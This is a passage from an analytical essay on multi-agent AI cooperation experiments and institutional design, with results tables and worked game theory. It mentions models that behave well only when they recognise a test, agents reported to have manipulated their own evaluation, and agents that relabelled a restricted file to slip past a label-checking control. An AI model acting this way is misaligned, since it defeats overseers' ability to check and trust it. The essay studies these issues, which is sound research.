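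Chen's averages form a crossed design with seven models and five rules, so the same calculation of shares applies to them.

| What the calculation includes | Model | Rule | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models and all five rules | 38% | 27% | 34% |
| Without the all-or-nothing rule | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| Without GPT-5.1 | 23% | 34% | 43% |

Leaving out one rule makes the model look far more important than the rules, while leaving out one model makes the model look less important. The pairing explains more than a quarter of the variation in every version. These figures don't account for differences between the 228 contexts, and the safest rule also varied from one context to another.

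The "poorest" rule was not clearly the safest for any model in any context, and it eliminated a poorest agent in 30% to 87% of games. Chen also compares the models with simulated cooperative agents that make occasional mistakes, and under this rule all seven models lost more members than the simulated agents did. The comparison is less useful for the other rules. Under the random rule, for example, the simulated agents had a fatality of 79%, so a model could beat them easily and still do badly.

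### Naming who will bear the loss

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for not clearly separating the effect of an environment from the measurable factors that produce it. Chen's main experiment has the same gap, because it shows that the rule matters but not which part of it does. Chen therefore ran a further test on GPT-5.1, in 17 contexts and 952 games. In some versions, the prompt no longer said that the game would eliminate the poorest or the richest agent, although the game still did so.

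| Version of the "poorest" rule | Rounds | Games that eliminated a poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Names the poorest | 1 | 81% |
| Names nobody | 1 | 22% |
| Names the poorest | 3 | 87% |
| Names nobody | 3 | 65% |
| Names the poorest, in neutral wording | 3 | 84% |
| Names the poorest, with a cooperative goal | 3 | 68% |
| Names the poorest, with survival as the only goal | 3 | 78% |

In the one-round game, naming the poorest agent raised these eliminations from 22% to 81%, although the payoffs were identical. Most of the difference seems to come from whether groups reached the target. Average payments were 29% of the target when the prompt named the poorest agent and 129% when it named nobody, so the poorest faced far fewer failures when nobody was named.

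Chen attributes this to "identity salience", the effect of pointing at a particular victim. A simpler explanation is that the deleted sentence also told the agents who would be eliminated. A rich agent that knows it will be the poorest can safely keep its resources. Without that information, even a purely self-interested agent would give up more, because it might be the one eliminated. The neutral wording favours this explanation, since it removed the dramatic language but kept the information, and the results barely changed. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell the agents who is at risk without using a label, for instance by giving a formula they have to work out.

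Hiding the name helped much less in the three-round game. After the first elimination, agents could see who had gone, and in 65% of the reasoning that Chen examined from this stage, they worked out the hidden rule. At least one agent did so in 43 of 44 games. But learning explains only part of the result, because Chen also reports that most of these eliminations happened in the first round, before agents had anything to learn from. With two rounds still to come, agents could miss the target once and pay in a later round, which they could not do in a one-round game.

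Hiding the name also did harm under the "richest" rule, where fatality rose by 29 percentage points in the three-round game. Rich agents that know they are at risk have a reason to fund the target themselves, which they lose if they aren't told. Hiding the details of a penalty may therefore protect one agent and expose another.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to real workplaces or markets, because the groups had only three members, who could not talk to each other, and the only possible loss was elimination. A company's agents might lose computing time or have their tasks reassigned, and could recover later. Each group also consisted of copies of one model, and the instruction to become the richest encouraged rivalry. The naming test covers only one model, which Chen chose because it was among those that the "poorest" rule harmed most. The better-supported finding is that a rule's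 safety has to be tested with the model it will govern.

### Testing an agent before it moves

Chen recommends that operators set limits in advance on how often a group may fail and how often it may exploit its weakest member. Operators would then run the actual model under each candidate rule and reject any rule under which the group exceeds those limits. This tests rules for a known model. An operator moving an agent into an unfamiliar market instead needs to find out how the agent behaves under rules that its developers did not have in mind.

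Developers can best imitate an unfamiliar market by holding out whole types of rule, such as contracts or public records, for the final test. If they adjust an agent using fines of 5 and 15 tokens, a test with a fine of 10 is hardly new. Caiata and colleagues left out one game at a time and predicted how training would carry over to it. Several published ways of describing games predicted well when both games in a pair were familiar, but lost their advantage when one was new. Tests on familiar rules could be just as misleading about how an agent will behave under new ones.

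A second test changes the rule midway and compares the agents with others that played under the new rule from the start. Repeating the switch with the agents' memories cleared shows whether any behaviour carried over from the old rule depends on the record of earlier rounds.

The last round of a game is also a change of regime, because nobody can retaliate after it. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through the first nine rounds of a ten-round game and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. A test that stopped after nine rounds would have missed this difference. These figures come from few games, since Affonso ran the largest models only once in each setting.

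Agents also need to meet partners unlike themselves, including some that always defect. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If x is the share of partners that cooperated in the previous round, a rough prediction of its cooperation rate is

92.8% × x + 4.5% × (1 − x)

The agent would cooperate 84% of the time if 90% of its partners cooperated, but 31% of the time if 30% did, so it could look generous in one market and selfish in another. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so partners could gain by defecting. Testing it only with copies of itself would probably not reveal how much a selfish partner could take from it.

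Changing the wording and the size of the payoffs is easy and can reveal that a cooperation rate depends on one prompt. Experimenters should vary these separately from the rules. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* also suggests varying the means of repair. A group that recovers quickly after one agent defects may be safer than one that cooperates slightly more but never recovers.

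### How many runs, and which results to report

Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a model or rule effect. Suppose results vary between groups with a standard deviation of σ, and there are n groups in each of the four cells. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

σ/√n for the model effect or the rule effect, and 2σ/√n for the interaction

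If σ is 20 percentage points and n is 25, the standard error is 4 points for the model and rule effects and 8 points for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the other two requires four times as many groups, or 100 per cell. An experiment with five runs per cell, as several on AI agents have had, could easily miss a large interaction.

Each group counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating copies that have interacted as independent, because they influence one another. Ten groups of five agents give ten independent results, and counting them as fifty makes the findings look more certain than they are.

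A report on an agent should give its worst result as well as its average. In Chen's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged almost the same fatality over the five rules (22% and 23%), but fatality reached 34% and 42%, respectively, under each model's worst rule. That difference matters to an operator who doesn't yet know which rule the agent will face.

An agent's worst results need checking, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is partly due to chance. If an agent's true cooperation rate is 70% in all 20 settings and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest measurement will typically be about 61%. Rerunning the worst few settings with new games shows whether the weakness is real. Chupilkin also recommends labelling every result with the institution that produced it, including who moves first and what each agent can see, so that others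 can judge how closely that institution resembles their own.

Each new version of a model needs to be tested again. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. Updating the model behind an agent could therefore change the agent's behaviour more than moving it to another market would, even if the agent keeps the same name.

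### When the model knows it is a test

Even a thorough test covers only the regimes its designers thought to include. Chen lists several things that could make a passing result worthless, including hidden communication between agents, larger coalitions and prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. A trial with three agents is weak evidence of what three hundred could organise, particularly if they find a way to communicate that the experimenter did not provide.

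A model that recognises a test is harder to assess. It may behave well because it expects someone to examine the results, as a trader does in a market that records every sale. Being tested is then itself a regime, and it applies in every cell of the table. A crossed design measures the effect of a rule by comparing results with and without it, but it can't measure the effect of testing because all its results come from tests.

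Agents may also try to influence the test. Törnberg reports that the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation organised efforts to manipulate how the company evaluated them. A cooperation score from such a test could not be taken at face value, even if every model had been tested under every regime.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by making trials look more like ordinary work and by varying the clues that a test is under way. If cooperation falls as the clues disappear, the earlier scores were too high. If it stays the same, the agent may be reliable, or it may still have noticed the test. Operators can get further evidence only by monitoring the agent after release, starting with transactions small enough that a betrayal would do little damage. But an agent that knows it is being monitored may behave well only while the monitoring lasts.

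## Can good institutions make up for selfish agents?

An agent that behaves well only while someone is monitoring it can still be useful if the monitoring never stops. Some researchers hope to make AI agents safe this way, by building institutions strong enough that the agents' own values hardly matter. Others argue that rules always leave gaps, and that selfish agents will exploit them.

### Making misbehaviour unprofitable

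The most ambitious case for institutions is *Institutional AI*, a framework by Pierucci and colleagues. It starts from a pessimistic view of training, in which a capable model may acquire goals its developers did not intend, hide them during tests and ignore instructions that conflict with them. Agents that pass every test individually may still collude when they interact. The framework therefore changes what agents gain by acting on their goals, rather than the goals themselves.

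Suppose an agent can gain Δu by breaking a rule, and the institution punishes this with a sanction S. If S is larger than the biggest Δu any agent could gain, nobody profits by breaking the rule alone. S has to be larger still if the institution misses some offences. This condition also doesn't cover groups, whose members may each gain more by colluding than any of them could alone.

The framework sets out these sanctions in a "governance graph", a public map of the statuses an agent can have and what moves it between them. The warnings, fines and suspensions in the Cournot market followed one such graph.

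Pierucci and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A norm states who must do what and when, and a rule also states a penalty for not complying. By this definition, training and prompts give an agent only norms. People often follow norms out of moral commitment or concern for their reputation, but AI systems may have no reliable equivalent, so their framework relies only on formal penalties.

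It also argues that institutions are easier to check as the number of agents grows. Checking that agents behave well together means examining every pair, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred, whereas it claims an institution needs checking only once, however many agents join. This assumes that a rule has the same effect on every population. But peer punishment worked in Boston and failed in Muscat, and of Chen's five elimination rules, the one that was safest for most models was among the most dangerous for Gemini 3 Pro. An operator would probably have to check the institution again for each new model.

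A more serious difficulty is that a sanction deters an agent only if it matters to that agent, and the framework assumes that nobody knows the agent's goals. Suspension should deter more agents than a fine, because almost any goal requires being able to act. But it would not deter an agent that could get everything it wanted from a single offence.

*Institutional AI* acknowledges that it moves the alignment problem from designing agents to designing institutions, where the number of possible designs is enormous.

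### Do the agents' own values still matter?

Other advocates of institutional design share this focus on the rules, but they are less willing to disregard what the agents want.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that aligning models matters but is not enough. It calls for sanctions that agents can understand, that come from a legitimate source, that fit the offence and that can be reversed, rather than for more punishment. It also argues that institutions should not maximise cooperation for its own sake, since some cooperation is harmful.

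Törnberg examines in more detail what an institution must do besides deter offenders. The table lists seven principles for designing AI institutions, with examples of how they might work in a scientific journal run by AI agents.

| Principle | In a journal run by AI agents |
|---|---|
| Those who use a shared resource help to maintain it | Agents earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
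| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors record their reasons, and authors can appeal to someone independent |
| Different functions stay separate | One process judges whether a result is sound, another how much attention it deserves |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers run on different models and give their verdicts before seeing the others' |
| Errors can be found and corrected | The journal rewards replication and links corrections to later work that relied on the error |
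| Humans set the direction | People choose the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| The institution learns | People compare alternative rules and revise them |

Törnberg has built such a journal, MoltJournal, which follows five of the principles. The principles come from research on human institutions, and Törnberg presents them as hypotheses because AI agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. The principles can also conflict. For instance, requiring reviews could produce careless ones, and promoting editors for past performance could concentrate power among those already in charge.

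In the Cosmos Institute's *of swarms and sand gods* (August 2026), Séb Krier, who leads frontier policy at Google DeepMind, compares relying on a model's values alone to trusting a single king to be benevolent. Krier would rather restrict what agents can do, but thinks this changes the alignment problem without removing the need for aligned models.

### Two routes to zero violations

An experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* shows what an agent's own restraint can add to a rule. An agent at one organisation, Alpha, held a restricted file and needed a specialist to complete a task. A specialist at another organisation, Beta, offered the highest payoff, but the agent could send Beta the file only with approval or after an authorised removal of sensitive content.

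Four models each worked through 96 scenarios under six regimes, making 384 runs per regime. With no rule, 46 of the 384 runs ended in a violation. The table shows three of the other regimes.

| Regime | Runs with an attempted violation | Runs with an actual violation | Runs that finished the task within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed written rule, no enforcement | 0 | 0 | 365 |
| Software that checks the file's current label | 46 | 22 | 358 |
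| Software that checks the file's original restriction | 51 | 0 | 367 |

No violations occurred under either the written rule or the better software, but only the written rule stopped agents from trying. The software blocked forbidden actions in 51 runs, and in 44 of these the agent then finished the task properly. If the software had failed, the blocked actions would have gone through.

This happened with the other software. In some scenarios, an agent could relabel or reformat the file, which changed its visible label to "allowed" although the original restriction still applied. All 22 violations came from these scenarios. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini had none. Every model could use this loophole, so whether it led to violations depended on the model.

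The written rule may not work as well in settings where agents lose more by obeying. Here, an agent that asked for approval still earned 9 points instead of 10. In the Cournot market, where a written rule barely reduced collusion, competing lowered each firm's profit by about a fifth.

### When a contract cannot tell situations apart

The software checked only the label, so it treated a relabelled file the same as a permitted one. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that gaps of this kind are unavoidable, and that only agents with some concern for others can fill them. The paper disagrees with advocates of institutional design less than its title implies. Three of its researchers, Huang, Truong and Jin, also co-wrote *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*.

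Huang and colleagues describe an agent's concern for others with a number, λ (lambda). The agent chooses whatever maximises

own payoff + λ × (total payoff of all players)

A selfish agent has λ = 0. The total includes the agent's own payoff, so its own points count 1 + λ times and everyone else's count λ times. In terms of the weight w from the token game, which compares a token in another player's hands with one's own,

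w = λ / (1 + λ)

When λ is 1, w is 0.5. Above that value of w, an agent contributes in the token game even without a fine. As λ grows, w approaches 1, where the agent values others' points as much as its own.

The argument about contracts comes from economics, where an incomplete contract is one that does not cover every possible situation. Suppose a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch multiply by 1.5 in a bad month and 2.5 in a good one. From a full lake, people can take 33 tons in a bad month or 60 in a good one, and the lake will refill. A contract that cannot refer to the growth rate has to set one limit for both. A limit of 33 wastes 27 tons in a good month, while a limit of 60 leaves the lake only 60% full after a bad one.

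Huang and colleagues call a set of situations "incontractible" if the contract cannot distinguish them and no single set of actions is best in all of them. For any rule, the "cooperation gap" is the average difference across situations between the best total payoff and the best total payoff that selfish agents could reach in equilibrium. They prove that under a condition called strict incontractibility, the gap is above zero for every rule the contract language allows.

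### A project with hidden effort

Hidden effort is the clearest case. Two firms, A and B, have their agents build software together. Each agent can cooperate or break the deal, and can put in high or low effort. Nobody else can verify how much effort it puts in. The points below are invented, but they follow the formula that Huang and colleagues used to build their games.

Without a contract, a selfish agent does best by breaking the deal whatever the other agent does, so each firm ends up with 4 points. A contract with a large enough fine makes both agents cooperate. But the fine cannot depend on effort, so the agents still choose how hard to work.

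| A's effort | B's effort | A earns | B earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| High | Low | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Low | High | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Low | Low | 12 | 12 | 24 |

If B works hard, A earns 18 by slacking and 16 by working hard, so a selfish A slacks. If B slacks, A earns 12 by slacking and 13 by working hard, so A works hard. In equilibrium, therefore, one firm works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 31. The total would be 32 if both worked hard, but that is not an equilibrium, and no fine for breaking the deal can make it one.

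The firms may not be able to settle who slacks, particularly if both agents are copies of the same model. In the equilibrium where the agents behave alike, each works hard a third of the time and the average total is 28. The contract still raises the total from 8 to between 28 and 31, which is 83% to 96% of the possible improvement. In this example, a good institution makes up for most but not all of the agents' selfishness.

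Prosocial agents could recover the rest. Slacking gains A 2 points but lowers the pair's total by 1, so A works hard if λ × 1 is more than 2. Once a contract prevents the firms from breaking the deal, this threshold is the same in every game built with the formula. At λ = 2, a firm values the other firm's points two thirds as much as its own, which is demanding but well short of complete selflessness.

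A contract would also work if its terms could depend on what each firm earned. Suppose it moves 3 points from the higher earner to the lower one. A firm that slacks while the other works now gets 15 points instead of 18, and the firm that works gets 16 instead of 13. Even a selfish agent would then do better by working hard, whatever the other firm does.

### How much the theorem proves

The theorem's conclusion almost restates its assumption of strict incontractibility. Strict incontractibility means that under every available rule, there are some situations in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium for selfish agents. If it holds, selfish agents must fall short in those situations, and their average loss must be above zero.

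The more informative results are two lemmas that explain when the condition holds. It holds if an agent can defect profitably without leaving evidence that the contract can use, as with hidden effort. It also holds if sanctions are capped and the temptation exceeds the cap. For example, if the largest fine anyone can collect is 8 points, fines won't deter an agent that gains 10 points by cheating.

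Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result no longer holds when a contract can cover everything relevant, or when it can impose unlimited payments that depend on the right facts. They regard such contracts as unrealistic. This is less obvious for AI agents than for people, because a platform can log every action and message. But logs don't reveal everything relevant. For example, a platform can count the tests an agent ran on its code without knowing whether the agent chose easy ones.

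Economists have disputed the general argument before. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that parties who can predict their future payoffs and commit not to renegotiate may be able to write a contract in terms of those payoffs, instead of describing every situation in advance. Critics replied that people can rarely rule out renegotiation. Software agents might rule it out more easily by handing the contract to a program that none of them can change, but they could not then fix a bad contract.

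The theorem also gives only a lower bound on the loss, equal to the probability of the rarest situation multiplied by the smallest loss from missing the best outcome. If these are 5% and 1 point, the guaranteed loss is only 0.05 points on average, and accepting it may be better than training a different kind of agent.

Prosocial agents also need information. The proof that they can close the gap assumes they know which outcome is best. That assumption is reasonable in the software project, because agents know their own effort. But fishers who care about each other and can't predict next month's growth rate will make the same mistakes as the contract.

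### Contracts and prosocial instructions in practice

Huang and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. In 27,000 games, two copies of a model faced business dilemmas, such as whether to enforce costly safeguards. Some prompts told the agents to maximise their own payoff, some told them to maximise the group's, and some did neither.

The experiment also compared three contract regimes. In the first, the agents could not communicate. In the other two, they had up to five turns to negotiate a contract. Nobody enforced the contract in the second regime, while software carried it out automatically in the third. The software could fine an agent, move points between agents or replace an agent's action, but it could not detect effort. The table shows the share of games in which both agents cooperated and worked hard, averaged over the models.

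| Game and instruction | No contract | Written but unenforced | Enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, selfish | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, neither | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, prosocial | nearly 100% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Stag hunt, selfish | 15% | 17% | 32% |
| Stag hunt, neither | 28% | 94% | 82% |
| Stag hunt, prosocial | 100% | nearly 100% | 98% |

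In a stag hunt, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too, at least before counting the effort it takes. The difficulty is trusting the partner to cooperate.

Huang and colleagues call these percentages "efficiency", but a game counts only if it reached the exact best outcome. A game in which one agent works and the other slacks scores zero, even though it would produce 31 of the 32 points in the earlier example. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents under enforced contracts cooperated 82% of the time and earned 63% as much as prosocial agents with no contract. In the stag hunt, they earned 87% as much, although they reached the best outcome in only 32% of games.

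When effort was not hidden, selfish agents under enforced contracts came within 16 percentage points of prosocial ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Contracts worked much better when they could cover everything that mattered, which supports the main argument.

The results for agents given neither instruction are harder to fit into either side's argument. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced agreement raised their success from 9% to 89%, although it changed no payoffs and could not mention effort. Most of these agents therefore needed neither fines nor an instruction to care about the group. Part of the effect may come from agents simply following the prompt, which told them to "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms."

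Instructions may also explain the perfect scores of the prosocial agents. The prompt listed the payoffs, so telling an agent to maximise the group's total came close to telling it which action to choose. The scores show what prosocial agents could achieve if someone built them, but not that training can produce them. Alignment training has had mixed success in producing values that carry over to new situations.

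A further test, on Grok alone, measured the effect of expecting enforcement. Agents saw the same fixed agreement, but some read that it would be enforced and others that it would not. They broke it in 4% of decisions when they expected enforcement and 27% when they did not. In a shared fishery, the figures were 51% and 85%. Belief in enforcement alone therefore reduced violations, though most of those in the fishery remained.

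### Bad laws in the fishery

The main fishery experiment had five agents and a lake with 100 tons of fish, and ran for up to 12 months. The largest sustainable total catch was 600 tons. Huang and colleagues varied the number of prosocial agents from none to five. Across all the contract regimes, groups of five prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups with none and kept fishing about four months longer.

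Unenforced agreements raised the catch by about 30 tons. Enforced agreements did not raise it, and lowered it by 28 tons when the fish reliably doubled each month. The theorem cannot explain this drop, because with a known growth rate the agents could have written an ideal contract in one sentence: each takes 10 tons a month. Instead, they set limits that were far too cautious and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was wasteful.

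Good intentions did not always help. In one set of five games, prosocial GPT-4o agents played under enforced contracts while the growth rate varied. The lake survived every time, but in three games the agents caught only about a ton each per month.

Selfish agents also tried to take more than the contract allowed, in 28% of rounds when software enforced it and in 39% when nobody did. The software cut their catch to the limit, so these attempts did no immediate harm, but an operator who looked only at the final catches would have missed them.

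### How prosocial are current models?

Huang and colleagues also estimated λ for each model by finding the value that best explains its choices in games with no hidden effort, no contract and no instruction about whose payoff to maximise. "Best explains" here means that the value makes the observed choices most likely. They also estimated how consistently each model picks the option it appears to prefer, because a selfish agent that chooses erratically can look generous by accident. The last column converts λ into the weight w.

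| Model | Estimated λ | 95% interval | Weight on another player's points (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.10 or more | 3.28 to at least 10 | 0.80 or more |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0 to 0.36 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 |

Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, has a λ clearly above zero. It was also the only model in *CoopEval* that often cooperated without a mechanism. GPT-5.4 Mini's choices best fitted a negative λ, as if it preferred others to lose, but the method did not allow values below zero.

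Huang and colleagues conclude that current models are not prosocial by default. However, the published example prompt describes the model as an adviser to a user, often a company with a rival. Good advisers put their client first, so a λ of zero may partly reflect loyalty to the user.

λ also does not seem to be a fixed property of a model. An unenforced agreement should make no difference to an agent with λ = 0, because the agent still does better by breaking it. Yet in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, the four models with estimates near zero reached the best outcome in at most 2% of games without such an agreement and in 59% to 100% of games after making one. Estimates from one regime are therefore a poor guide to how these models behave under another.

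### One selfish agent among prosocial ones

Huang and colleagues accept that a single defector can ruin a prosocial group. If four fishers each take their sustainable 10 tons from a full lake and the fifth takes 56, only 4 tons are left, which is less than the 5 tons the lake needs to recover. In the software project, a prosocial agent with a λ above 0.5 would keep cooperating with a firm that broke the deal, because cooperating still raises the total. It would end up with −2 points while the other firm earned 22.

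A prosocial goal can also backfire when no agents are selfish. In another part of *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, four agents each requested a share of 100 units of computing power. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 Mini agents to maximise everyone's welfare instead of their own principal's, the group's efficiency fell from 99.7% to 82.5%. Some agents requested enough for everybody, so the total went far over the limit. A cap on requests brought efficiency back up to 96%. The researchers noticed this in only one model, after their main analysis, so it needs a separate test.

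Prosocial agents therefore need a way to recognise each other and divide up the work. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code or prompts before cooperating, but an operator could display one prompt and run another. Even the real prompt is weak evidence of how an agent will behave, because the same line about being cooperative had opposite effects on different models in Han and colleagues' interrogation game.

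Someone else would have to certify the agents. The developer knows the model best but has a commercial interest in passing it. A platform could run its own tests, but it profits from admitting more agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which draws on a 2026 workshop held with the Brookings Institution, calls for standard identities for agents, registries of models, tests of how agents interact and continuous monitoring. An independent body could use these to issue certificates, which would have to cover both the model and its prompt and expire when either changed. This certification system would itself be an institution, and it would have to be built before anyone could rely on agents being prosocial.

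### Who writes the rules

Advocates of institutions face a similar problem, because someone has to choose the rules and enforce them. The blog post *AI and Productive Relations 3* asks who writes the rules for artificial agents, who benefits from them, who can contest decisions and who controls the infrastructure. It argues that technical safety work does not settle these questions.

One option is to let the agents write their own rules, as they did in the fishery. A rule there needed only three of five votes to pass, so a majority could vote itself most of the fish. The software may also do something other than what the agents agreed. Huang and colleagues used a separate model to turn each contract into code, but did not measure how faithfully the code matched the contract.

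Törnberg would have people choose the goals and acceptable risks, and answer to those affected. Experiments can show whether agents follow a given goal, but not whether the goal is legitimate. This leaves open which people should make these choices in a market for AI agents that spans many countries and belongs to a private company.

### When the institution is the problem

A sanction larger than the gain from disobeying enforces a harmful rule just as effectively as a good one. If a marketplace's owner secretly favours its own products and suspends any agent that tells customers, agents that depend on the marketplace will keep quiet. The less an institution relies on agents' values, the less those values can protect anyone after someone captures it. People have also enforced harmful norms on each other. In an experiment by Abbink and colleagues, punishment led players to make contributions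 that left the group poorer.

Advocates of prosocial agents can reply that an agent with good values might refuse to follow such a rule, or report it, but λ alone would not make it do so, because the total it multiplies includes only the players in the game. Two sellers with a high λ would value each other's profits and so have even more reason to collude against their customers, whose losses are not counted. A high total can also be divided unfairly. An agent that maximises the total would choose 100 points for one player and none for the other over 49 each. Huang and colleagues recognise this, and chose games in which the outcome with the highest total was also the fairest.

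Advocates of institutions can answer that appeals, public records and reversible sanctions make capture easier to notice and undo. These safeguards work only if the people who hear the appeals are independent of whoever has captured the institution. Dividing power among several institutions would help, but it would also slow decisions and create more rules that can conflict.

The agents' values can also be captured. A company that trains a model decides whose welfare counts, and that decision applies to every copy in every market. Customers can compare a marketplace's published rules with what it does, but they cannot read a model's values from its weights, so a developer who secretly taught its agents to favour certain people might go undetected for much longer than a marketplace that broke its own rules.
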